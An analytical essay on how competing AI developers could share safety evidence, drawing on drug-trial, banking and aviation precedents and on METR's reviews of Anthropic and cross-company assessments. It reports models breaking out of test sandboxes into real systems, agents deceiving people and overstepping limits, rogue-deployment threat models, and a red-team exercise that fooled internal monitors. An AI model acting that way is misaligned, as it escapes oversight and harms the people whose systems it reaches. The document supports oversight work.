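Even with the full trial reports, Jefferson and colleagues couldn't say whether Tamiflu prevents pneumonia or the other complications, because the treatment trials had never defined them. Similarly, an AI developer that stages tests for sabotage has to decide beforehand what counts as an attempt, or reviewers won't be able to tell from the transcripts whether one occurred.

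Such a delay matters even more for AI, because the Cochrane team waited more than three years for Roche's full offer and a frontier model may be obsolete much sooner than that. Roche could keep selling Tamiflu while it argued. An AI developer would have less reason to stall if it couldn't take its proposed step until it handed over the records.

### Giving every bank the same portfolio

Banks' risk estimates resemble AI developers' more closely than drug trials do, because they often concern rare losses and the bank gains from a low estimate. Regulators require each bank to hold capital, a cushion of its own funds, in proportion to its risk-weighted assets. These are its loans and investments, each multiplied by a weight for how risky it is. Many large banks calculate the weights with their own models. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets. A $100 million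 loan with a weight of 50% then requires $5 million of capital, and lowering the weight to 30% frees $2 million.

A low total could mean that a bank holds safe loans or that its model is lenient. To tell these apart, regulators asked banks to assess the same imaginary holdings. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 major banks did this for lending to governments, banks and companies. The committee, which sets international banking standards, also used supervisors' data on more than 100 banks.

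Most of the variation in the wider data came from differences in what banks held, but the committee also found "material variation driven by diversity in bank and supervisory practices", according to Investment Executive. When banks assessed the same portfolio, most of their risk weights were within 10% of each other, with some outliers, Khaleej Times reported.

The spread was far wider for the trading book, the assets a bank holds to buy and sell. *Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review* reports that, of 15 banks, some calculated measures at 3% of the median and others at more than 2,500%. If the median were $1 million, those figures would be $30,000 and more than $25 million. Typical disagreements were presumably much smaller than these extremes, but they arose even though the test used simple positions and traded assets have far more price history than catastrophes do.

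The committee considered requiring more disclosure and clearer guidance, as well as firmer limits such as minimum risk levels for some assets. National supervisors could also compare their banks with foreign ones and act on the differences. In 2017 the committee described a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights at the peak of the financial crisis, according to Better Regulation. Its revised rules include an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can push its total below the result of a standard formula. According to its page on *RCAP Thematic assessments*, the committee can't assess consistency under the new rules until countries have fully implemented them, so it hasn't yet measured whether the rules narrowed the spread.

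AI developers could run the same exercise with little effort. An assessor would give them all the same file, containing transcripts, elicitation records and a description of the safeguards, and ask each for a risk estimate. If one developer's estimates were a third of the others' across many files, the group would have good reason to question that developer's estimates of its own models. Using the same files would help the group tell whether a low estimate reflects lenient judgment or a safer model, which it can't do while each developer assesses something different.

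But, like scoring rules, the exercise wouldn't catch a developer that skews only the estimate for its own step. It also measures disagreement rather than error, so it would miss a bias all the developers share. Banks eventually learn which borrowers default, so supervisors can compare a model's forecasts with losses, at least for ordinary loans.

A floor on reported probabilities would limit how far a developer could lower the average by understating its risk. In the earlier example, one developer's false report of 2% pulled the average down to 3.8%. Counting every report below 3% as 3% would have raised the average to 4.2%, above the 4% limit. But the floor would be hard to set. Bank regulators can fit a standard formula to decades of losses, whereas AI developers would have to choose a number by judgment and would probably argue over it as much as over the risk itself.

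### Pooled flight data

In October 2007 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry launched a programme called ASIAS, short for Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. It looks for dangerous patterns before they cause accidents. As listed by the NBAA (2019), a trade association for business aviation, the pool includes:

- data on flight operations, including routine monitoring of how crews fly
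- safety reports written by aviation staff
- reports of near mid-air collisions
- reports of mechanical problems
- information about airports and heliports

Analysts can use shared safety data to find, for example, unstable approaches to landing. *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing* (Mark) gave the data-sharing program's membership as 47 airlines, 88 business operators and 12 universities.

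The airlines' data goes to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. MITRE removes details that identify the operator and combines the data before sharing the analysis (NBAA, 2017). According to ASIAS's *About* page, the founders won trust by guaranteeing that sensitive information would be used only to advance safety. The programme's rules bar punitive use of the data.

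MITRE's own history, McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, credits ASIAS with a large part of the country's safety record. MITRE is not a neutral judge, and American flying was already getting safer for other reasons before ASIAS began in 2007. The evidence that rival airlines will share safety data is stronger than the evidence of how many accidents the sharing prevented.

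ASIAS was also never meant to detect an airline that slants its reports. The protections that persuade airlines to join make it hard to hold any single airline accountable. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that even the FAA's safety inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS.

For AI, the closest match is a pool of incidents and near misses, such as agents that broke out of a test environment. Developers could learn from one another's failures without repeating them first, and a neutral holder could keep the raw records. But anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation. Dozens of airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so an unnamed flight record could have come from many of them. With five AI developers in a pool, each would recognise its own incidents and have only four candidates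 for the rest, and a model's tools and writing style will often identify the company.

A group deciding whether one developer may take its next step needs to know whose model the evidence describes, so it can't use anonymous evidence. The ban on punishment would also be harder to keep. An airline can report a bad landing and keep flying, but a developer that reports a bad incident may have to pause, which could cost it more than most fines. A promise to use the data only for safety would therefore reassure a developer much less than an airline.

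## What have reviewers found behind AI developers' risk conclusions?

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. In October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. It was much more critical of Anthropic's arguments, and in May it said that the evidence Anthropic gave did not support this conclusion, even though METR accepted it.

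### The two sabotage reports

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, which assessed whether the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the draft with and without redactions, along with other internal material. METR could therefore check whether the redactions removed anything important, which readers of the public version can't do. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and it agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic also published a review by two of its own researchers.

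This was an easy test of the process. Few people thought these models could cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic lost little by being open and had little reason to look for a lenient reviewer. Both would change if the risk were plausibly large. Anthropic also meant its conclusion to cover some future models, which reviewers can't test yet.

The second report was about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and the report's full text, including five passages missing from the public version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. Part of its confidence came from evidence outside the report, namely that the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

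Two weeks later METR published a more direct check on one part of the case. A staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In the earlier five-factor example, these findings would bear on the chance that monitoring misses a harmful attempt. Reading a risk report is a poor way to estimate that chance, because the report can't include vulnerabilities its writers don't know about.

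### A survey of 16 employees

METR published its most detailed objections in May 2026, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that its Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that a model able to do research without people could speed up dangerous work, including work on more powerful AI. Models were already scoring near the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer rule it out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

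The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 0.1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 employees had ticked it straight away, the survey could have shown only that each thought the replacement less likely than not. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting staff enter any percentage.

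Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had come to think less of the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR this in correspondence, saying that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

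METR published two versions of this review. In the original, METR treats the miscounted answer as a significant problem. It dropped this point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR recommends the original because it covers the report as Anthropic first issued it. Anthropic had already disclosed the five higher answers in the document it published with the model, but the missing answer became known only through the correspondence.

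Following up only the inconvenient answers can skew a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose all 16 employees are undecided, and each would tick the lowest box 70% of the time whenever asked. About five will give a higher answer the first time. If Anthropic asks only those five again, about three or four will switch to the lowest box, and there is a 17% chance that all five will. If it also asked the other 11 again, about three would switch to a higher answer, and the total number choosing the lowest box would barely change.

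METR considered the follow-ups a minor problem and saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic had given METR only summaries of the conversations. If Anthropic had shared the messages, METR could have quickly read all five short exchanges and seen what Anthropic asked and how the employees replied.

The wording of the survey may also have encouraged low answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter tier of Anthropic's safety rules, and staff read in the first line that their answers would be a main input in ruling that tier in or out. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well, because its own trials with programmers had made it sceptical of people's impressions of how AI affects their work.

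*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who writes code much faster still has to wait for training runs, but the speedup staff reported is a poor measure of how much faster the models are improving.

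METR had other objections that a better survey would not have answered. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI progress enormously even if people still chose the direction of research, as long as AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with a comparison of how models perform in each field.

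### Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the argument

METR graded Anthropic's reasoning separately from its conclusions. Four of the claims it graded were:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
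| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR was unsure of the second claim, in which Anthropic infers low risk from the model's limits, but accepted the third. From the evidence in the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low". Anthropic privately sent more information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough. METR was persuaded by its own testing of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field.

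A made-up example shows how much more the outside evidence could contribute than the survey. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that the model can automate such a field, and thinks that if it can, there is a 90% chance someone would have reported it by now. Months without a report then lower the 10% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1%. Now suppose the survey had a 95% chance of coming out as it did if the model is incapable, and still a 60% chance if it is capable, because the lowest box is so wide and the follow-ups went in one direction. On its own, the survey lowers the 10% only to about 6.6%.

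METR criticized Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 but had other reasons to accept the conclusion. A reviewer who reported only that METR agreed would have given readers too much confidence in the next conclusion Anthropic reached by the same method. METR's criticism also isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion.

Those other reasons depended on Anthropic having released the model. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, by which time many people had tried Opus 4.6. Developers deciding whether one of them may take an irreversible step will have only what that developer hands over and what an assessor can test beforehand, not months of experience with the consequences. METR judged that the published part of that evidence would not have been good enough in this case. Its verdict also did not cover Mythos Preview, the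 stronger model that Anthropic had by then.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, with very different access to information for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the section where Anthropic had raised its risk rating to "low". They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They questioned the report's methodology, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted a week later in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusion follows from the stated facts, but they have to rely on Anthropic for those facts.

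The review of 5 November, on automated research, was part of a much larger assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, read the private version of the risk report, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

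Here the private version gave a noticeably different impression from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

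The difference matters because Anthropic has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the test under Anthropic's rules is whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the reason. The public sentence put Anthropic below the threshold, but the private passage left open whether it had crossed it. Nobody could call the public sentence false, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic may have chosen it in good faith because it suspected that its estimate was too high. Either way, readers did not learn that the company might already be over the threshold, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission.

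METR questioned whether Anthropic was still below the early warning threshold, which determines what precautions the company's rules require, but accepted that the catastrophic risk was low.

Even with this access, METR could not measure the acceleration precisely. Its main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, it got 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment and read only the redacted, published version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently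 meet" it.

Anthropic also withdrew one of METR's checks partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed the withdrawal, so readers at least know that this evidence is missing.

### Who controlled what METR could publish

METR's May review fell under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication as well as redact the text. The terms for the three most recent reviews show a striking pattern:

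| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | The public report, a private supplement and correspondence | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | The internal report | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| 5 November 2026, automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in the accompanying assessment |

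Anthropic redacted most in November, when METR had the deepest access and the company had given up its veto. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR knew far more than it had in May, but readers of its published assessment had to take more on trust than METR considered ideal. The absence of redactions in May may be weak evidence of Anthropic's openness, because METR had seen less that Anthropic would have wanted to hide.

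A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, since reviewers may soften criticism they expect to cause trouble. Jurkovic and colleagues report that during Anthropic's review of the text they changed only wording and some points of method, and none of their conclusions. In May Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This weakened the veto considerably, because if the review had never appeared, people would have known it existed and could have concluded that Anthropic had blocked it.

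METR said in May that it wanted redaction to be the only power the companies had, and by November Anthropic had agreed to this. METR could also state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the new arrangement as "employee-like access" and promises that METR will publish its results.

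Contract terms cannot remove every pressure on reviewers. Anthropic did not pay METR for the November assessment, but Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

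### Written answers in place of records

An assessor that can't get the records can ask the developer to put specific facts in writing. METR tried this with OpenAI in 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. METR ran its own tests of the model and also used an assurance checklist, a set of questions about it that OpenAI answered in writing. METR relied on those answers without seeing the records behind them.

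A developer's written answers are more reliable than its judgments but less reliable than evidence an assessor can check. Suppose an assessor asks whether the developer trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless, which would make the reasoning less useful for spotting bad behaviour. An employee or a later investigation could expose a false "no", so lying is riskier than understating a probability. But the assessor can't check the answer before deciding, and the developer can word it to be true but incomplete. A good checklist therefore contains narrow questions, such as whether any training run rewarded harmless-looking reasoning.

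OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of that check. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A year later, in some of its faster evaluations, METR still relied heavily on what developers told it. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers about the model's abilities and the controls on it, and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, half the minimum time that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest access level. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before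 METR approved the final text.

An assessor can do some checking with 212 scores. If a developer lowered a few of them, those might look odd beside the rest, and outsiders can repeat the public benchmarks once the model is on sale. But if the developer had put little effort into elicitation on every test, all the scores would be too low and none would look odd.

### The transcripts that Anthropic missed

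A developer can also give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. If an assessor had asked Anthropic at the end of July 2026 how many times its models had broken into real systems during its hacking tests, "three" would have been an honest answer.

It was wrong because Anthropic's first search had missed the January break-in, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The company says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and used an AI agent to search the large volume of material. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

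Anthropic then widened the search from 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is too few to rule out a search that misses about half of all incidents. A search that catches each incident independently with probability 0.47 would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). An assessor could get a better estimate by planting fake incidents among the transcripts without telling the people running the search. If the search caught all 30 of 30 realistic fakes, the assessor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten incidents of that kind.

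The model in the fourth incident was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in March and took some reassurance from the lack of major incidents in public use. Anthropic already had the transcript of this break-in at the time but had not identified it. The incident might not have changed METR's verdict, since it happened in a test and the model had been told that the targets were simulated, but it was clearly relevant to whether Opus 4.6 might do serious harm on its own. More than two dozen written questions and an unredacted report had not revealed the incident because Anthropic didn't know about it. Its staff found the transcripts only when they had to hand over the actual records.

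## Which arrangements already make competing developers share evidence?

Few arrangements require frontier developers to hand over their records, and most send evidence to an assessor or a government. Two send something directly to competitors, but neither requires developers to share test records. Competing developers came closest to pooling evidence in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their internal systems.

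### One assessor for four developers

The pilot covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR describes five steps in its executive summary:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.
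3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a public report on the industry, which no company had the right to approve.

METR sent the companies a draft of the public report as a notice a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

This design let the four companies contribute to one assessment without showing each other their files. Because METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, it can repeat the assessment at regular intervals without waiting for a new release. This schedule suits a group worried about irreversible steps, because a developer can take some of them, such as handing its research over to AI agents, without releasing anything.

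METR asked whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence behind each answer.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agents do serious harm? | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own; eight open-ended challenges; the companies' accounts of how they use agents | Agents finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but are much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents |
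| Would they try? | Incidents in public reports; incidents the companies reported privately; cheating in METR's own tests | Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to get through hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Would they get away with it? | Tests of models without written reasoning; the companies' statements about training and monitoring; one attack on a company's monitors | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality and could fail against a deliberate attack |

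METR could check some of this evidence much better than the rest. It ran the challenges itself, and they ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. But the private incident reports contained only what each company had noticed and chosen to share. Anthropic can't have told METR about the January break-in, for example, because it didn't find the transcripts until August.

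Part of the third answer also relied on the companies' statement that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. This matters because a monitor that reads the reasoning is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR had some independent support from testing how much worse the models performed without written reasoning. It had also learned enough about their architecture to conclude that the most capable ones could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

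METR discovered new vulnerabilities through three weeks of work inside Anthropic, in which a researcher attacked the monitors. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A model has to do much of its planning in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard.

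An Anthropic employee had proposed that exercise separately from the pilot, and METR said it would like to do the same elsewhere. METR's most direct evidence about monitoring therefore came from one of the four companies, and the other three might have had better or worse monitors.

METR concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. But it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR published the report on 19 May, two months after the assessment period ended. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A group deciding on a step that month would have needed a newer assessment.

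### Silent exit and other concessions

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could read METR's conclusions about it before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose an assessor invites six companies to such an exercise. Each has a one in five chance of getting a seriously embarrassing private report, and every company that gets one leaves. The chance that at least one leaves is 74% (1 − 0.8⁶). The published report will cover only the companies that stayed, so it will look reassuring however many left. In METR's exercise, readers know that four companies stayed to the end but can't tell whether a fifth started and left.

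A pool with a fixed membership would largely avoid this problem. If five developers belong to it and the assessor's report covers four, everyone can identify the fifth and, by the logic of unraveling, suspect that its results were bad. METR could get most of this benefit by announcing the participants at the start. Some companies might then refuse to join, which is presumably why METR let participants leave silently.

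When a company redacted or anonymised its own information, METR noted this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgment subjective. It said that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies did remove a number of details that supported METR's main claims, and readers of the public report can't tell which claims those details would have strengthened.

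METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the core assessment. It needs good relations with the companies to do this work at all, and says this influenced both the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. Leaving out such claims is reasonable, but an assessor has a reason to do so more freely when a company can withdraw.

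METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. Such comparisons aren't necessary in a general report on the industry, but a group needs them to decide whether a particular developer may go ahead. If three companies have good monitoring and the fourth has poor monitoring, it is accurate to say that monitoring is "of variable quality", but the group can't tell from that which company to stop. METR knew more than this and could presumably have told the group if the agreements had allowed it.

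METR stands by its conclusions despite these concessions. It wants future assessments, its own or others', to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. The pilot did show that four competitors would let the same outsider read their best models' reasoning and publish an industry-wide assessment they couldn't block.

### More access to fewer companies

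METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company process in late 2026. Its list of risk assessment exercises has one later entry, dated August to October 2026. Judging by the dates, this is METR's single-company assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November.

The access was far deeper than in the pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. It included:

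- measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and from reinforcement learning, which then rewards it for doing tasks well
- the amount of computing spent on training in each domain
- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model
- interviews with relevant staff

An assessor with records like these can check a developer's estimate and also look for reasons it might soon be out of date, such as a bottleneck about to slow progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. So other developers could read the conclusion but not the evidence they needed to check it or compare it with their own experience.

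Anthropic made the redactions to avoid helping other developers, who were also the readers best able to judge the evidence. METR tried to compensate with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, from which a rival could learn what kinds of evidence METR had relied on. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report. He also thinks Congress should see the full text, and endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena the company. A subpoena would give Congress the evidence without sharing it with competitors, if Congress kept it confidential.

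In October Anthropic made the deeper access more permanent. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can redact what they publish but cannot veto it.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes, which cited TechCrunch. Repeatability matters because six people inside one company can learn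 a lot that nobody outside can reproduce.

The pilot gave METR a moderately detailed view of four companies, and the later exercise gave it a very detailed view of one. A pool would need a very detailed view of every member. For later assessments, METR proposes that developers work with it to produce and share analyses of internal incidents, of whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and of how much AI automation is accelerating the growth of capabilities. If several developers agreed to all three, an assessor could compare them on the same questions. So far, the Anthropic assessment covers acceleration in depth, and no comparable assessment of another company has come out.

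The amount of work may become a problem, since five companies and three analyses would make fifteen projects. If each took as much work as the Anthropic assessment (two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks), one round would take about 410 staff-weeks, or half a year for a team of sixteen. By then, some of the assessed models would be out of date. Later rounds should go faster because the assessor would already know the companies' systems, and permanent on-site staff would not have to start from nothing each time.

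### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, both companies temporarily eased some external safeguards for the tests. This let the testers see more of how the models themselves behaved, including answers that a filter might have blocked for a customer.

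Anthropic looked for sycophancy (flattery of the user), self-preservation, help with human misuse, whistleblowing, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models. Anthropic was more worried about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found some sycophancy in every model except o3. VentureBeat reports that both companies found that models trained to reason before answering resisted attempts to get around their safeguards better than general chat models did.

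A rival's tests are valuable because they are likely to miss different flaws than the developer's own tests do. Suppose each company's tests miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If the two sets of tests fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss the flaw only 9% of the time. If both companies use the same public benchmark, both will miss it 30% of the time. A cross-test can also get around weak elicitation, because a developer that puts little effort into testing its own model can't control how hard a competitor tries.

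Competitors may not try hard when they test each other's models. In a two-way exchange, each company knows the other is writing about it at the same time, so each has some reason to be polite. Politeness did not suppress everything, since Anthropic published its concerns about two of OpenAI's best-known models. Companies might be less polite in an exchange among five, particularly if an assessor assigned the pairings so that no company tested the one testing it.

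The larger limitation is that the companies tested models that were already public. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was not among them. Testing after release can reveal a flaw in time to fix it, but it can't inform the decision to release a model or cover models that a company uses only internally. To test for either purpose, a developer would have to let a competitor use its most valuable product before anyone else outside the company could.

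Each company also received a model to test without its history. Anthropic could learn how o3 behaved in Anthropic's own scenarios, but not how often it had misbehaved inside OpenAI or how many versions OpenAI had tried before it. Cross-tests are useful for correcting underestimates of what a model can do under pressure, but much less useful for estimating how often rare failures happen in ordinary work.

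### What the Frontier Model Forum's members tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of AI developers, runs the only standing channel described here through which competitors send each other safety information. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or a way to poison its training data
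- threats, such as the methods of people trying to gain unauthorised access to models
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary and says it enables the signatories to share. Such an agreement gives members permission and a secure way to share, but apparently no duty to report what they find. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), confirmed in testimony in June that the channel is private, so outsiders can't tell how much passes through it or whether a member shares little because it has found little.

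The Forum's public description also leaves unclear whether members exchange full test records or only summaries. This matters less for the first two categories than for the third. If OpenAI sends Google a prompt that gets past its safeguards, Google can try it on its own model within minutes. A company that receives the details of an attacker's account or method can search its own logs for them. In both cases, a short message contains all the evidence the recipient needs.

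A capability of concern is different because other developers can't repeat the test on an unreleased model. If a developer reports that its model can now plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, the others may still have good reason to believe it, since the news is bad for the company that shares it. They can also look for the same ability in their own models, and finding it would partly confirm the report. But a report that a developer tested for the ability and found nothing worrying would be nearly worthless as evidence without the transcripts and the elicitation record.

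The channel works best when its members want the same thing. They all want to keep out the same hackers, and sending a warning does the sender little harm. Their interests conflict over whether one of them should pause, and the agreement gives nobody the right to demand evidence for that decision.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) doesn't present the channel as a means of oversight. Its issue brief separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that a mechanism that mixes them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The warning has some merit, because engineers will share a half-understood vulnerability more readily if doing so doesn't also start a formal investigation. A pool would probably need both the existing channel for quick warnings and a separate procedure, with fixed requirements, for evidence used to decide whether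 a step goes ahead.

### What laws and pledges require

Governments can demand evidence whether or not a developer wants to share it. The laws passed so far mostly require published plans, summaries and incident reports, and they make developers share little of the underlying evidence with anyone.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking for records. Developers that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, including their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

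Random samples are much better than samples the developer picks, but five is very few. If a model cheated in 10% of its test runs, five random transcripts would show no cheating 59% of the time. An official who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one case would need 29 transcripts. The right to ask for more samples therefore matters more than the initial five, as long as the AI Office has the staff to read them. The samples also cannot reveal an evaluation that the developer left out of its report.

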